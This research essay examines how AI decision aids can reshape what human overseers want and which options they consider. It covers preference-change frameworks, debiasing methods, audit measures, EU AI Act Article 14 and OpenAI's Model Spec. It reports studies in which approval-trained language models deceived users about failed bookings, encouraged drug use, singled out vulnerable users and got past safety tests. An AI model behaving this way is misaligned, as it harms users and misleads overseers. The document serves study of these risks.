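The starting-point rule can stop people from changing for the better, though it looks safest because it seems to give the system no reason to change anybody. If a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The rule can also push people away from their starting point. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he was.

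The poet's case is also a problem for the reflective rule, because even if everybody agreed that his ambition was the right one to honor, pursuing it would produce a man who rejected it. The rule also gives great power to whoever decides what an overseer would want on reflection, since that person can attribute almost any preference to the overseer.

The end-point rule matters most in practice, because Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles it. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a good rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

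The last rule in the table is the researchers' own proposal. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if every reachable state of mind rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which any alternative that is better for some states of mind is worse for others. In the housing example, suppose the caseworker would choose B without the software. By her original aims, C is 3 points better than B. But if she had seen B eight times, she would rate C one point lower than B, so the rule forbids the software from switching her to C. The rule applies even if she has never seen B, because she could reach that state of mind. And since states of mind include beliefs, the rule can block a policy she would welcome if she were informed, because she would reject it if she were misinformed.

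Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct answer to the question of whose preferences count. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that answers it.

### Role standards, protected options and limits on influence

One response is to stop treating preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences derive from people's values and reasons, so an AI system should meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. They say a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and doesn't pretend to know which option is best when the choice is hard. It puts the person's values ahead of passing requests where necessary, and leaves room for those values to develop.

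A simpler fix would be to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This works when people change their minds because they learned something, but not when their values have changed, since neither the old nor the new values are necessarily better informed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that much existing training relies on standards. When raters compare two answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they judge how well each answer meets a criterion rather than report what they want for themselves. For the housing office, this suggests asking whether a proposal meets the published duties of a housing officer, which stay the same however often a caseworker sees B. Repeated exposure could still influence a caseworker's judgment of whether a proposal meets those duties, so reviewers who don't use the software would be a better choice.

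Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, propose protecting people's long-term agency, which they define as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. They argue that a system designed to do what people intend will tend to simplify those intentions, because simple goals are easier to satisfy. This can happen even if the system does not seek power and correctly identifies what people want.

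In one simulation, a person repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward, while random outside influences change how much the person values each one. Over 10,000 steps, the person keeps using several options. The simulation then adds an AI system that recommends the option it expects the person to value most and raises that option's value. One option comes to dominate, even though each increase is only 1/200 the size of the random influences.

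The nudges matter because they accumulate. Over 10,000 steps, a steady push of 0.005 moves a value by 50, while random pushes of size 1, equally likely to go up or down, typically leave it about 100 from where it started. The steady push also keeps favoring whichever option is already ahead. The person in the simulation ends up with more total reward than without the AI, so the loss of the other options would show up as an improvement in a satisfaction survey.

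Giving the AI only the person's original values reduced the effect but didn't prevent it. A fixed limit on how far the AI could change the options' value did preserve the options. Because all four options were equally good on average and the person never resisted the nudges, the simulation shows how options could disappear but doesn't estimate how often this would happen to real people.

Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems maximize expected approval plus a separate term for agency. For one person, this term is

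$$K = \sum_i U_i \, f(g_i)$$

where $f(g_i)$ is the value of goal $i$ after the system acts, including the person's ability to achieve it. $U_i$ is 1 if that value has not fallen, and otherwise a number that penalizes the loss. The formula has a gap. It multiplies the penalty by the goal's remaining value, so if a goal disappears entirely and its value is zero, the penalty is zero as well. Penalizing the size of the drop would fix this. A harder problem is that the researchers expect AI systems, rather than people, to do more and more of the work of judging how actions affect agency. The overseer would then depend on the system to report what the overseer had lost.

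In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad, and propose to govern how preferences change. They describe layers of preference, from passing wants and practical goals to identity and lasting values. Their model also separates the AI's action from the way designers present it, so an agency could regulate a menu's layout even if it couldn't inspect the model behind the menu.

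They would allow a system to pursue a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- The system doesn't create too much conflict between the layers, for example by pushing someone to earn more for their family at the cost of time with them.
- The person endorses what happened when they look back on it.
- The system shifts preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed, compared with a baseline such as no system or a human tutor.
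- The system doesn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When the system is uncertain what the person wants, it keeps their future options open.

In the housing example, suppose the office allowed the software to raise a remedy's felt value by at most 2 points. B's felt value would stop at 8, and the caseworker would still choose C whenever it appeared. To enforce this limit, however, the office would have to measure B's felt value and estimate what it would have been without the software.

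Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits, the baseline or the methods of measurement, and they report no experiment. They acknowledge that a no-system baseline is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. Their framework lets a system do more than Carroll and colleagues' unanimity rule does, but only because someone else has made more of the value judgments.

### When changing somebody's mind is legitimate

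Advice and education can change what people want, so it is hard to object to AI influence in general. Teachers try to make students care about subjects that bored them, and patients go to therapy hoping to change. A caseworker who learns from a colleague how eviction affects children may start to care more about preventing it. A decision aid that could never have that effect would be less useful than a good colleague.

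None of these researchers wants to stop people's preferences from changing. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They usually prefer the first, because it allows changes that come from good arguments or evidence. The difficulty is finding a test that allows such changes but rules out what happens to Bob.

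The proposed tests produce different results in two versions of the housing example. In the first, the caseworker underrates C until the software shows her reliable figures on how well C works. In the second, she comes to like B because the software keeps showing it to her.

| Test | Reliable figures for C | Repeated display of B |
|---|---|---|
| She endorses the change afterward | Passes | Passes |
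| Her factual beliefs are no less accurate | Passes | Passes if only her taste changed |
| The shift is small and slow | May fail | Passes until it reaches the limit |
| Her other options stay open | Passes | Fails |
| Every state of mind she could reach agrees | Fails, because she would object while misinformed | Fails if she would have found C unaided |

Limits on how much or how quickly a system may change people's views can block a good argument, which may change someone's mind in a minute, and still permit slow conditioning. Testing whether the influence leaves people's options open works best here, but a lawyer who persuades a caseworker to stop considering an illegal remedy could wrongly fail this test.

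Later endorsement is the most intuitive test, but it shares the end-point rule's weakness, since a converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Real conversations support this concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. In some, users had adopted false beliefs that Claude had validated, then acted on them, for example by ending relationships or moving home. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. But some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude soon regretted it and felt the words weren't their own. Regret is therefore good evidence that something went wrong, but a lack of regret is only weak evidence that nothing did.

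Colburn's account of covert influence suggests also testing whether the change survives once the person knows its cause. The office could tell the caseworker that she has seen B eight times and C never, then ask her to compare them again. This would be easy, but it might not undo the influence, since warnings about bias didn't protect people who had used a slanted writing assistant.

### What trained systems have shown

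The strongest experimental evidence on approval training comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that had already received safety training, talk to simulated users who rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then retrained the model on these ratings and repeated the process.

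Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted approval. When only 2% of users would reward such answers, it learned to identify those users and behaved badly only toward them. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with the vulnerable 2%.

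Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful behavior. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced it only slightly, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation in a real language model. But the users were also language models, and in most of the scenarios their standards stayed the same. The booking users, for example, gave good ratings because they couldn't see the error. The closest match to a judge changed by the system was a scenario in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation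 more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

Sharma and colleagues found that real users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. They also tested a preference model, which predicts human ratings for use in training. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion. Training on these ratings or scores could therefore encourage such answers, though the study didn't retrain a model to test this.

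The study found no confirmed case in which a user's value judgments had become distorted. But it could detect a case only if the user recognized the harm in the same conversation, so it would have missed most such cases.

The people who rate a model's answers also aren't always the people it has influenced. Developers often pay raters, and typical training uses judgments of single interactions, according to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The model is therefore less likely to have changed the raters' judgment, but training can miss effects that appear only after repeated use. Williams and colleagues cite chatbots that developers already retrain on users' reactions, and note that recommender systems commonly work this way. Among decision aids, ICE's detention tool came close to the second half of the loop in 2014, when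 the agency adjusted the scoring to match what supervisors had been deciding.

None of these studies follows the same overseers and decision aid from a changed preference to a retrained system that changes the preference further. The argument for this feedback loop still rests on mathematical models and simulations. To test it, an agency could retrain one version of its software on approvals from regular users and another on judgments from similar staff who had never used it, then compare their recommendations.

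### The loop within "Gradual Disempowerment"

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could lose control of society without a sudden takeover. As Sharma and colleagues summarize the argument, AI systems outcompete people for roles in the economy and culture. As people become less necessary to the economy and culture, they also become less able to keep both in line with human values.

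The approval loop could begin earlier, while people still make the final decisions. Sharma and colleagues expect that teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone before AI competes by itself. These teams could win if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects the people's values less well. The loop is one way their work could move away from those values, because an overseer could approve every decision while the approvals became a less reliable sign of the aims the overseer started with.

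This outcome depends on approvals being the main evidence of success. A housing office also hears from tenants, courts and its own accountants, who haven't spent the year looking at the same two remedies. If evictions rise while approvals stay at 100%, they can see that something is wrong even if the caseworkers can't.

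## Methods for keeping other options in view

A rise in evictions can show that an AI aid's menu lacks good remedies, but only after tenants have lost their homes. Other safeguards work before the decision. They address problems at different steps, so a method that helps an analyst question a record may do nothing for a caseworker whose software has no button for the option they need.

### Comparing explanations in a matrix

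Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, is a method for interpreting evidence by comparing several explanations of it. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues who think differently, then lists the evidence and marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The best-supported explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, which isn't always the one with the most evidence for it.

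Here is how a matrix might have looked for the school in Minab.

| Evidence | Part of the naval base | Disused | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target database lists it as military | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It stands beside a naval base | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A fence separates it from the base | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It has three public entrances | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
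| It has a play area | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The database entry is consistent with all three explanations because an old entry can outlast a change in the building's use. Only the last three rows help distinguish between the explanations.

The matrix's result depends on which explanations the analyst lists as column headings. If the analyst had listed only "barracks" and "arms depot," the evidence in the last three rows would have counted against both. A careful analyst would take this as a sign that an explanation was missing, but a hurried one might pick the likelier of the two. The exercise is also much easier for someone who already knows the answer.

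Tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have been disappointing. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who used no particular method. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. A statistical correction worked better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the error by 61%.

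*The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how 50 analysts worked. Those trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) skipped some of its steps. The study found mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, and some evidence that it made judgments less consistent. An earlier experiment, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008), found that ACH reduced this bias only in people without professional experience of analysis.

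These are good reasons not to rely on ACH for weighing evidence. They are less relevant to whether it helps analysts find missing explanations, because Mandel and colleagues gave the analysts the full list of possible answers. A better test of that would use cases where the true explanation is unusual and compare how many analysts list it with and without ACH.

ACH also takes time. At 20 minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours. A military could reserve it for old entries and sites near civilian buildings, and use automatic checks, such as the reported change to Maven, to decide which entries need it.

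### Assigning someone to disagree

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the group's preferred view. The advocate can add missing options to those the group considers, but only by suggesting an alternative as well as criticizing the plan. In a 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than giving people only an expert's recommendation.

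Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that included someone who really held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate did. People may find it easier to dismiss an argument when they know the speaker was assigned to make it.

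An agency can't order sincere disagreement, but it can look for people who already disagree and make sure the decision-maker hears from them. That isn't always enough, as the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes showed.

Software can also play devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested a language model that argued against another system's recommendations during group discussions. They found signs that it helped groups rely on the recommendations more appropriately. It is cheaper than a human dissenter, but if the same kind of model writes both the list of options and the objections, both may omit the same unusual options.

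### Writing down aims before seeing the menu

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) that people usually start with the alternatives in front of them, when they should start with what they want to achieve. Before opening the software, a caseworker in the housing office would list the aims, such as keeping the tenant housed, recovering the rent and keeping the children at their school. The caseworker would then ask why each one matters, to separate real aims from means, and think of ways to achieve each aim. "Recover the rent" might suggest a repayment plan, and "keep the tenant housed" might lead the caseworker to ask why the tenant stopped paying.

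People often overlook many of their own objectives when they list them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, such as choosing an internship, and then to mark every objective that applied on a longer list. Participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later marked, and the missing ones were about as important to them as the ones they had thought of.

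*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) found that people produced more and better alternatives when they used their objectives as prompts.

These results support using both kinds of list, with the person's own list first. Clinicians followed this order in the diagnosis trial by McDuff and colleagues, but the trial didn't test the order, so they might have done as well seeing the model's list first.

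The main drawback of writing a list of aims for each case is the time it takes. At ten minutes a list, a caseworker with 30 cases a day would need five hours. The office could instead write one list for each common type of case, with help from tenants, and have caseworkers add to it when a case is unusual. But a ready-made list can also have gaps, and caseworkers may stop looking beyond it.

### Making a first judgment without the software

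An interface can require people to think before they see a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs with 199 people. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping its flavor. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked.

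With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they received only a suggestion with an explanation. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance the most. An agency that chooses software by asking its staff which version they like could therefore reject the one that best prevents over-reliance. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

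Experts who record their own judgment before seeing an AI's advice may become too resistant to it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and considered it less useful. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording their findings first didn't slow them down.

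Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the software is right. Suppose a first judgment lowers the share of wrong advice people follow from 60% to 40%, but also lowers the share of right advice they follow from 90% to 85%. Assume that rejecting right advice is always a mistake. Over 100 cases, the result is as follows.

| Advice that is right | Mistakes avoided | Mistakes added | Net effect |
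|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cases | 8 | 3 | 5 fewer mistakes |
| 80 cases | 4 | 4 | No change |
| 90 cases | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 more mistakes |

The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why a first judgment can be a good safeguard when the tool is mediocre and a bad one when it is excellent.

Both experiments measured how people used the software's advice, but not whether they thought of options the software had missed. Making a first judgment could help people think of such options if the interface asked for a list instead of one answer. It would help little if they had to choose from the same menu.

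### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person names a hypothesis or an option and the software presents the evidence for and against it, without making a recommendation. This lets the overseer, rather than the system, decide what to examine.

One way to measure evidence is its weight. For a hypothesis $h$ and a piece of evidence $e$, the weight is

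$$w = \ln \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a caseworker thinks a tenant's arrears are due to a late benefit payment. If 60% of tenants with late benefit payments have a letter from the benefits agency, compared with 3% of other tenants in arrears, the letter is 20 times as likely under this hypothesis, so its weight is about 3.

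*Towards the New XAI* (Le et al., 2024) tested a version of this approach with people judging house prices. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. They also relied less on the software when it was wrong, although they ignored good information slightly more often.

The result is encouraging, but judging house prices is much simpler than choosing a treatment or a military plan. Evaluative AI also leaves the person to supply the hypotheses, which is the difficult part when nobody has thought of the best option. It could offer a starting list, but this would bring back the problem of choosing what goes on it.

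The display should distinguish neutral evidence from missing evidence. If the housing file records only income and arrears, it has no evidence about why Ana paid late. Software that displayed a weight of zero would make her explanation look unsupported, when the office had never recorded the relevant fact.

### A "none of these" entry that leads somewhere

A survey experiment suggests that letting overseers add options to an incomplete menu isn't enough to keep other options in view. Schuman and Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. When people could answer freely, only 2.4% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. When the interviewer read out these four problems and invited people to name a different one if they preferred,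 60% chose one of the four.

Professionals may go outside a list more readily in a survey than at work, because answering a survey takes little thought and has no consequences. In the sepsis experiment, physicians chose plans outside the software's short list most of the time, but they could see the whole grid and select another plan with one click, which is much more help than a blank text box gives.

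A "none of these" entry should be as easy to select as any other option. It should let the overseer describe what is missing and send the request to a named person who has to answer by a deadline. This adds work, since someone has to deal with 50 requests if 5% of 1,000 decisions lead to one, but designers can also use the requests to find out which remedies the schema lacks.

When a list is reliable, letting overseers write in their own option can do harm, as Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez found with prediction lists. For tasks like those, a write-in could trigger a second opinion before anyone acts on it.

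### Showing what the ranking leaves out

Occasionally showing overseers a low-ranked option can help correct errors in the ranking, and it gives developers data about options that past menus excluded. This carries little risk when the overseer can decline the option, because the software only displays it and does not act on it. The added option can still waste the overseer's time or act as a decoy that makes another option look better.

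Picking omitted options at random is inefficient if most are minor variations on one plan. Software could instead group its options by approach and show one from a group missing from the menu, with a label explaining why it was included. The office should start doing this early, because in the toy case random display stopped helping once the caseworker was used to the regular menu.

A ranking method can't display an option that the schema can't record, so overseers also need a way to change the schema. *DARE* (Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, 2026) proposes a framework for decisions in which the aims and criteria are unclear at the start or change along the way. People express their criteria, see how the software represents those criteria, and revise both the criteria and the representation as they learn more. The researchers note that most existing tools for comparing options are built on the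 assumption that people can specify their criteria in advance.

Weak supervision, one technique in the framework, could supply the labeled past cases a risk model needs before it can use a new field. People write rough rules that label many old cases at once. For example, a caseworker could write a rule that fills in the pending-benefits field whenever an old note contains "benefit confirmed." Some labels would be wrong, and cases without notes would remain blank, but developers wouldn't have to wait years for new data.

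Chatzimparmpas and Dimara want people's criteria to keep developing, but a shared database needs some stability. If every caseworker could redefine "arrears," the office couldn't compare its cases. A reasonable compromise would let any caseworker propose a change and try it on a copy of the data, while a small group that includes caseworkers and tenants decides which changes go into the official schema. The group should publish its reasons when it rejects a change.

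### Measures an auditor could compute

An auditor would learn more about a menu from three measures than from approval and override rates. For each case, let $M$ be the menu, $C$ the consideration set, and $E$ a list of workable options that experts write without seeing the menu.

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Share of decisions outside the menu | Decisions for an option not in $M$, divided by all decisions |
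| Share of options added by people | Options in $C$ but not in $M$, divided by all options in $C$ |
| Coverage | Options in both $M$ and $E$, divided by all options in $E$ |

Researchers have already used measures similar to two of these. In the sepsis study, physicians who were shown two or three plans chose something outside the menu in 61.5% of their decisions. The diagnosis trial checked whether each list contained the confirmed diagnosis, which is a form of coverage with only one option in $E$. The share of options added by people is a proposal, as is the following method for auditing coverage.

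Suppose the housing office has expanded its software to generate a range of remedies and show the caseworker the best few. An auditor picks 50 past cases and asks three housing advisers who have never used the software to list workable remedies. They list 200, an average of four per case. The auditor then checks what happened to each remedy.

| What happened to the remedy | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
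| The software showed it | 90 | 45% |
| The software generated it but didn't show it | 10 | 5% |
| It fits the schema, but the software didn't generate it | 20 | 10% |
| It doesn't fit the schema | 80 | 40% |

The menu covers 90 of the 200 remedies, or 45%. A longer menu could add at most ten of the missing remedies, whereas a wider schema could add up to 80. If the caseworkers had considered everything on the menu and thought of 30 missing remedies on their own, their consideration sets would have covered 120 remedies, or 60%.

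This count gives a trivial remedy the same weight as an excellent one. The auditor should therefore also ask the advisers to pick the best remedy in each case, and report how often the software left it out. If the software left it out in 15 of the 50 cases, the omission rate is 30%.

The experts will miss some options too. If two of them work independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose one lists 20 remedies and the other lists 15, with 10 in common. The second expert found half of the first expert's remedies, so a reasonable guess is that the second expert found half of all the remedies that exist:

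$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together the two experts named 25 remedies, which leaves an estimated five that neither thought of. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both experts had the same training and tend to think of the same remedies.

At 20 minutes per case, three advisers would need a combined 50 hours to each review 50 cases. An agency could do this once a year, but not for every decision. Each measure can also mislead on its own. A developer could raise coverage by showing hundreds of options, so an auditor should also report the menu's length. If few decisions fall outside the menu, the menu may be excellent, or staff may have stopped looking elsewhere. Low coverage would suggest the second explanation. Agencies shouldn't set a target for decisions outside the menu, since staff could meet it by rejecting the menu's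 options for no good reason.

### Policies that require a human decision

Most oversight rules deal with a later step. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and found three approaches.

| What the policy does | Number | Main weakness, according to Green |
|---|---|---|
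| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | An agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them |
| Emphasizes human discretion | 14 | People often override software in ways that make decisions worse |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the policies defines "meaningful" |

Policies that ask for meaningful human input generally expect people to be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the software. Green argues that these conditions either don't improve decisions or are very hard to meet. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often detained people despite recommendations to release them.

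The survey's conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms has exceptions. Green acknowledges one, the child abuse hotline where workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. But the survey defines human oversight as a person's judgment when the software makes a specific prediction or decision, and by then the schema and the menu of options already exist.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The agency would publish this justification and couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

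Reviewers could ask which options the software leaves out and how the agency checked for omissions. But a single approval before launch would not be enough. ICE stopped its tool from recommending release more than four years after introducing it nationwide. Catching a change like that would require agencies to get new approval whenever they add or remove an option, or change a cut-off that determines who qualifies for one. That would slow down useful changes too, so minor additions might need only a public notice.

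### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in policing, migration, employment and public benefits. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

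These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for systems used in areas such as those above, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to software like Maven.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly protects the overseer's control over the final decision, but an overseer can disregard a recommendation without knowing that a better option exists. The duty to make a system's limitations understandable could cover missing options, since an incomplete list of remedies is a limitation. But the article doesn't explicitly require developers to disclose which options a system can't represent, or to provide a way to add them. Regulators could close much of this gap by asking for a coverage test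 as evidence that overseers understand the system's limits.

Article 6 could also exempt some menus altogether, because it excludes certain systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as software that only does preparatory work for an assessment. A developer might argue that assembling a file or listing options is preparatory. That argument should fail if the list affects what people choose, but someone has to show that it does. The exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, so it couldn't apply to most risk scores about people. The SCHUFA ruling, which comes from data protection law, similarly depends on how strongly a score determines the decision.

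### OpenAI's Model Spec

A company's rules for its model can affect options earlier, while the model is writing those options. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Model Spec's five values is now human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

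Under OpenAI's new guidelines, GPT should briefly explain the important trade-offs when a task has several reasonable approaches that the user would probably want to compare (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, 2026). If a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to learn, GPT should let the user choose between having the work done and doing it together. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

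OpenAI also wants GPT to use what it knows about a person without deciding for them. In one of the document's examples, a user who once asked for help to stop ordering sweets on impulse now wants to order a cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait, rather than simply placing the order or refusing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes guidance that GPT can point out overlooked consequences and help users reflect, but shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. This bears on whose preferences a system should satisfy, because it keeps a model from acting on the preferences of an imagined, better-informed version of the overseer. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them poor guides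 to difficult cases.

The Model Spec addresses the range of options more directly than Article 14 does, because it covers when a model should present alternatives. However, the model still decides which approaches are reasonable and whether the user would want to compare them. If it generates only typical approaches, it can explain their trade-offs honestly and still omit the best approach. The guidance on trade-offs doesn't require it to describe how it searched or what it rejected.

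The document also protects the final decision more firmly than it protects the comparison of options. Its highest level, which no instruction in a conversation can override, includes cooperation with people who have the authority to monitor, correct or stop the model. The guidance on agency and on comparing approaches consists of defaults, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of the defaults. A company that builds a decision aid on GPT could therefore probably tell it to present a single plan. A caseworker who sees only the finished product might not know about that instruction.

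OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the document. An agency considering one of these models could test it on the auditor's 50 cases, first with its normal settings and then with the developer's instructions. Any fall in coverage would show how many options the instructions had removed.
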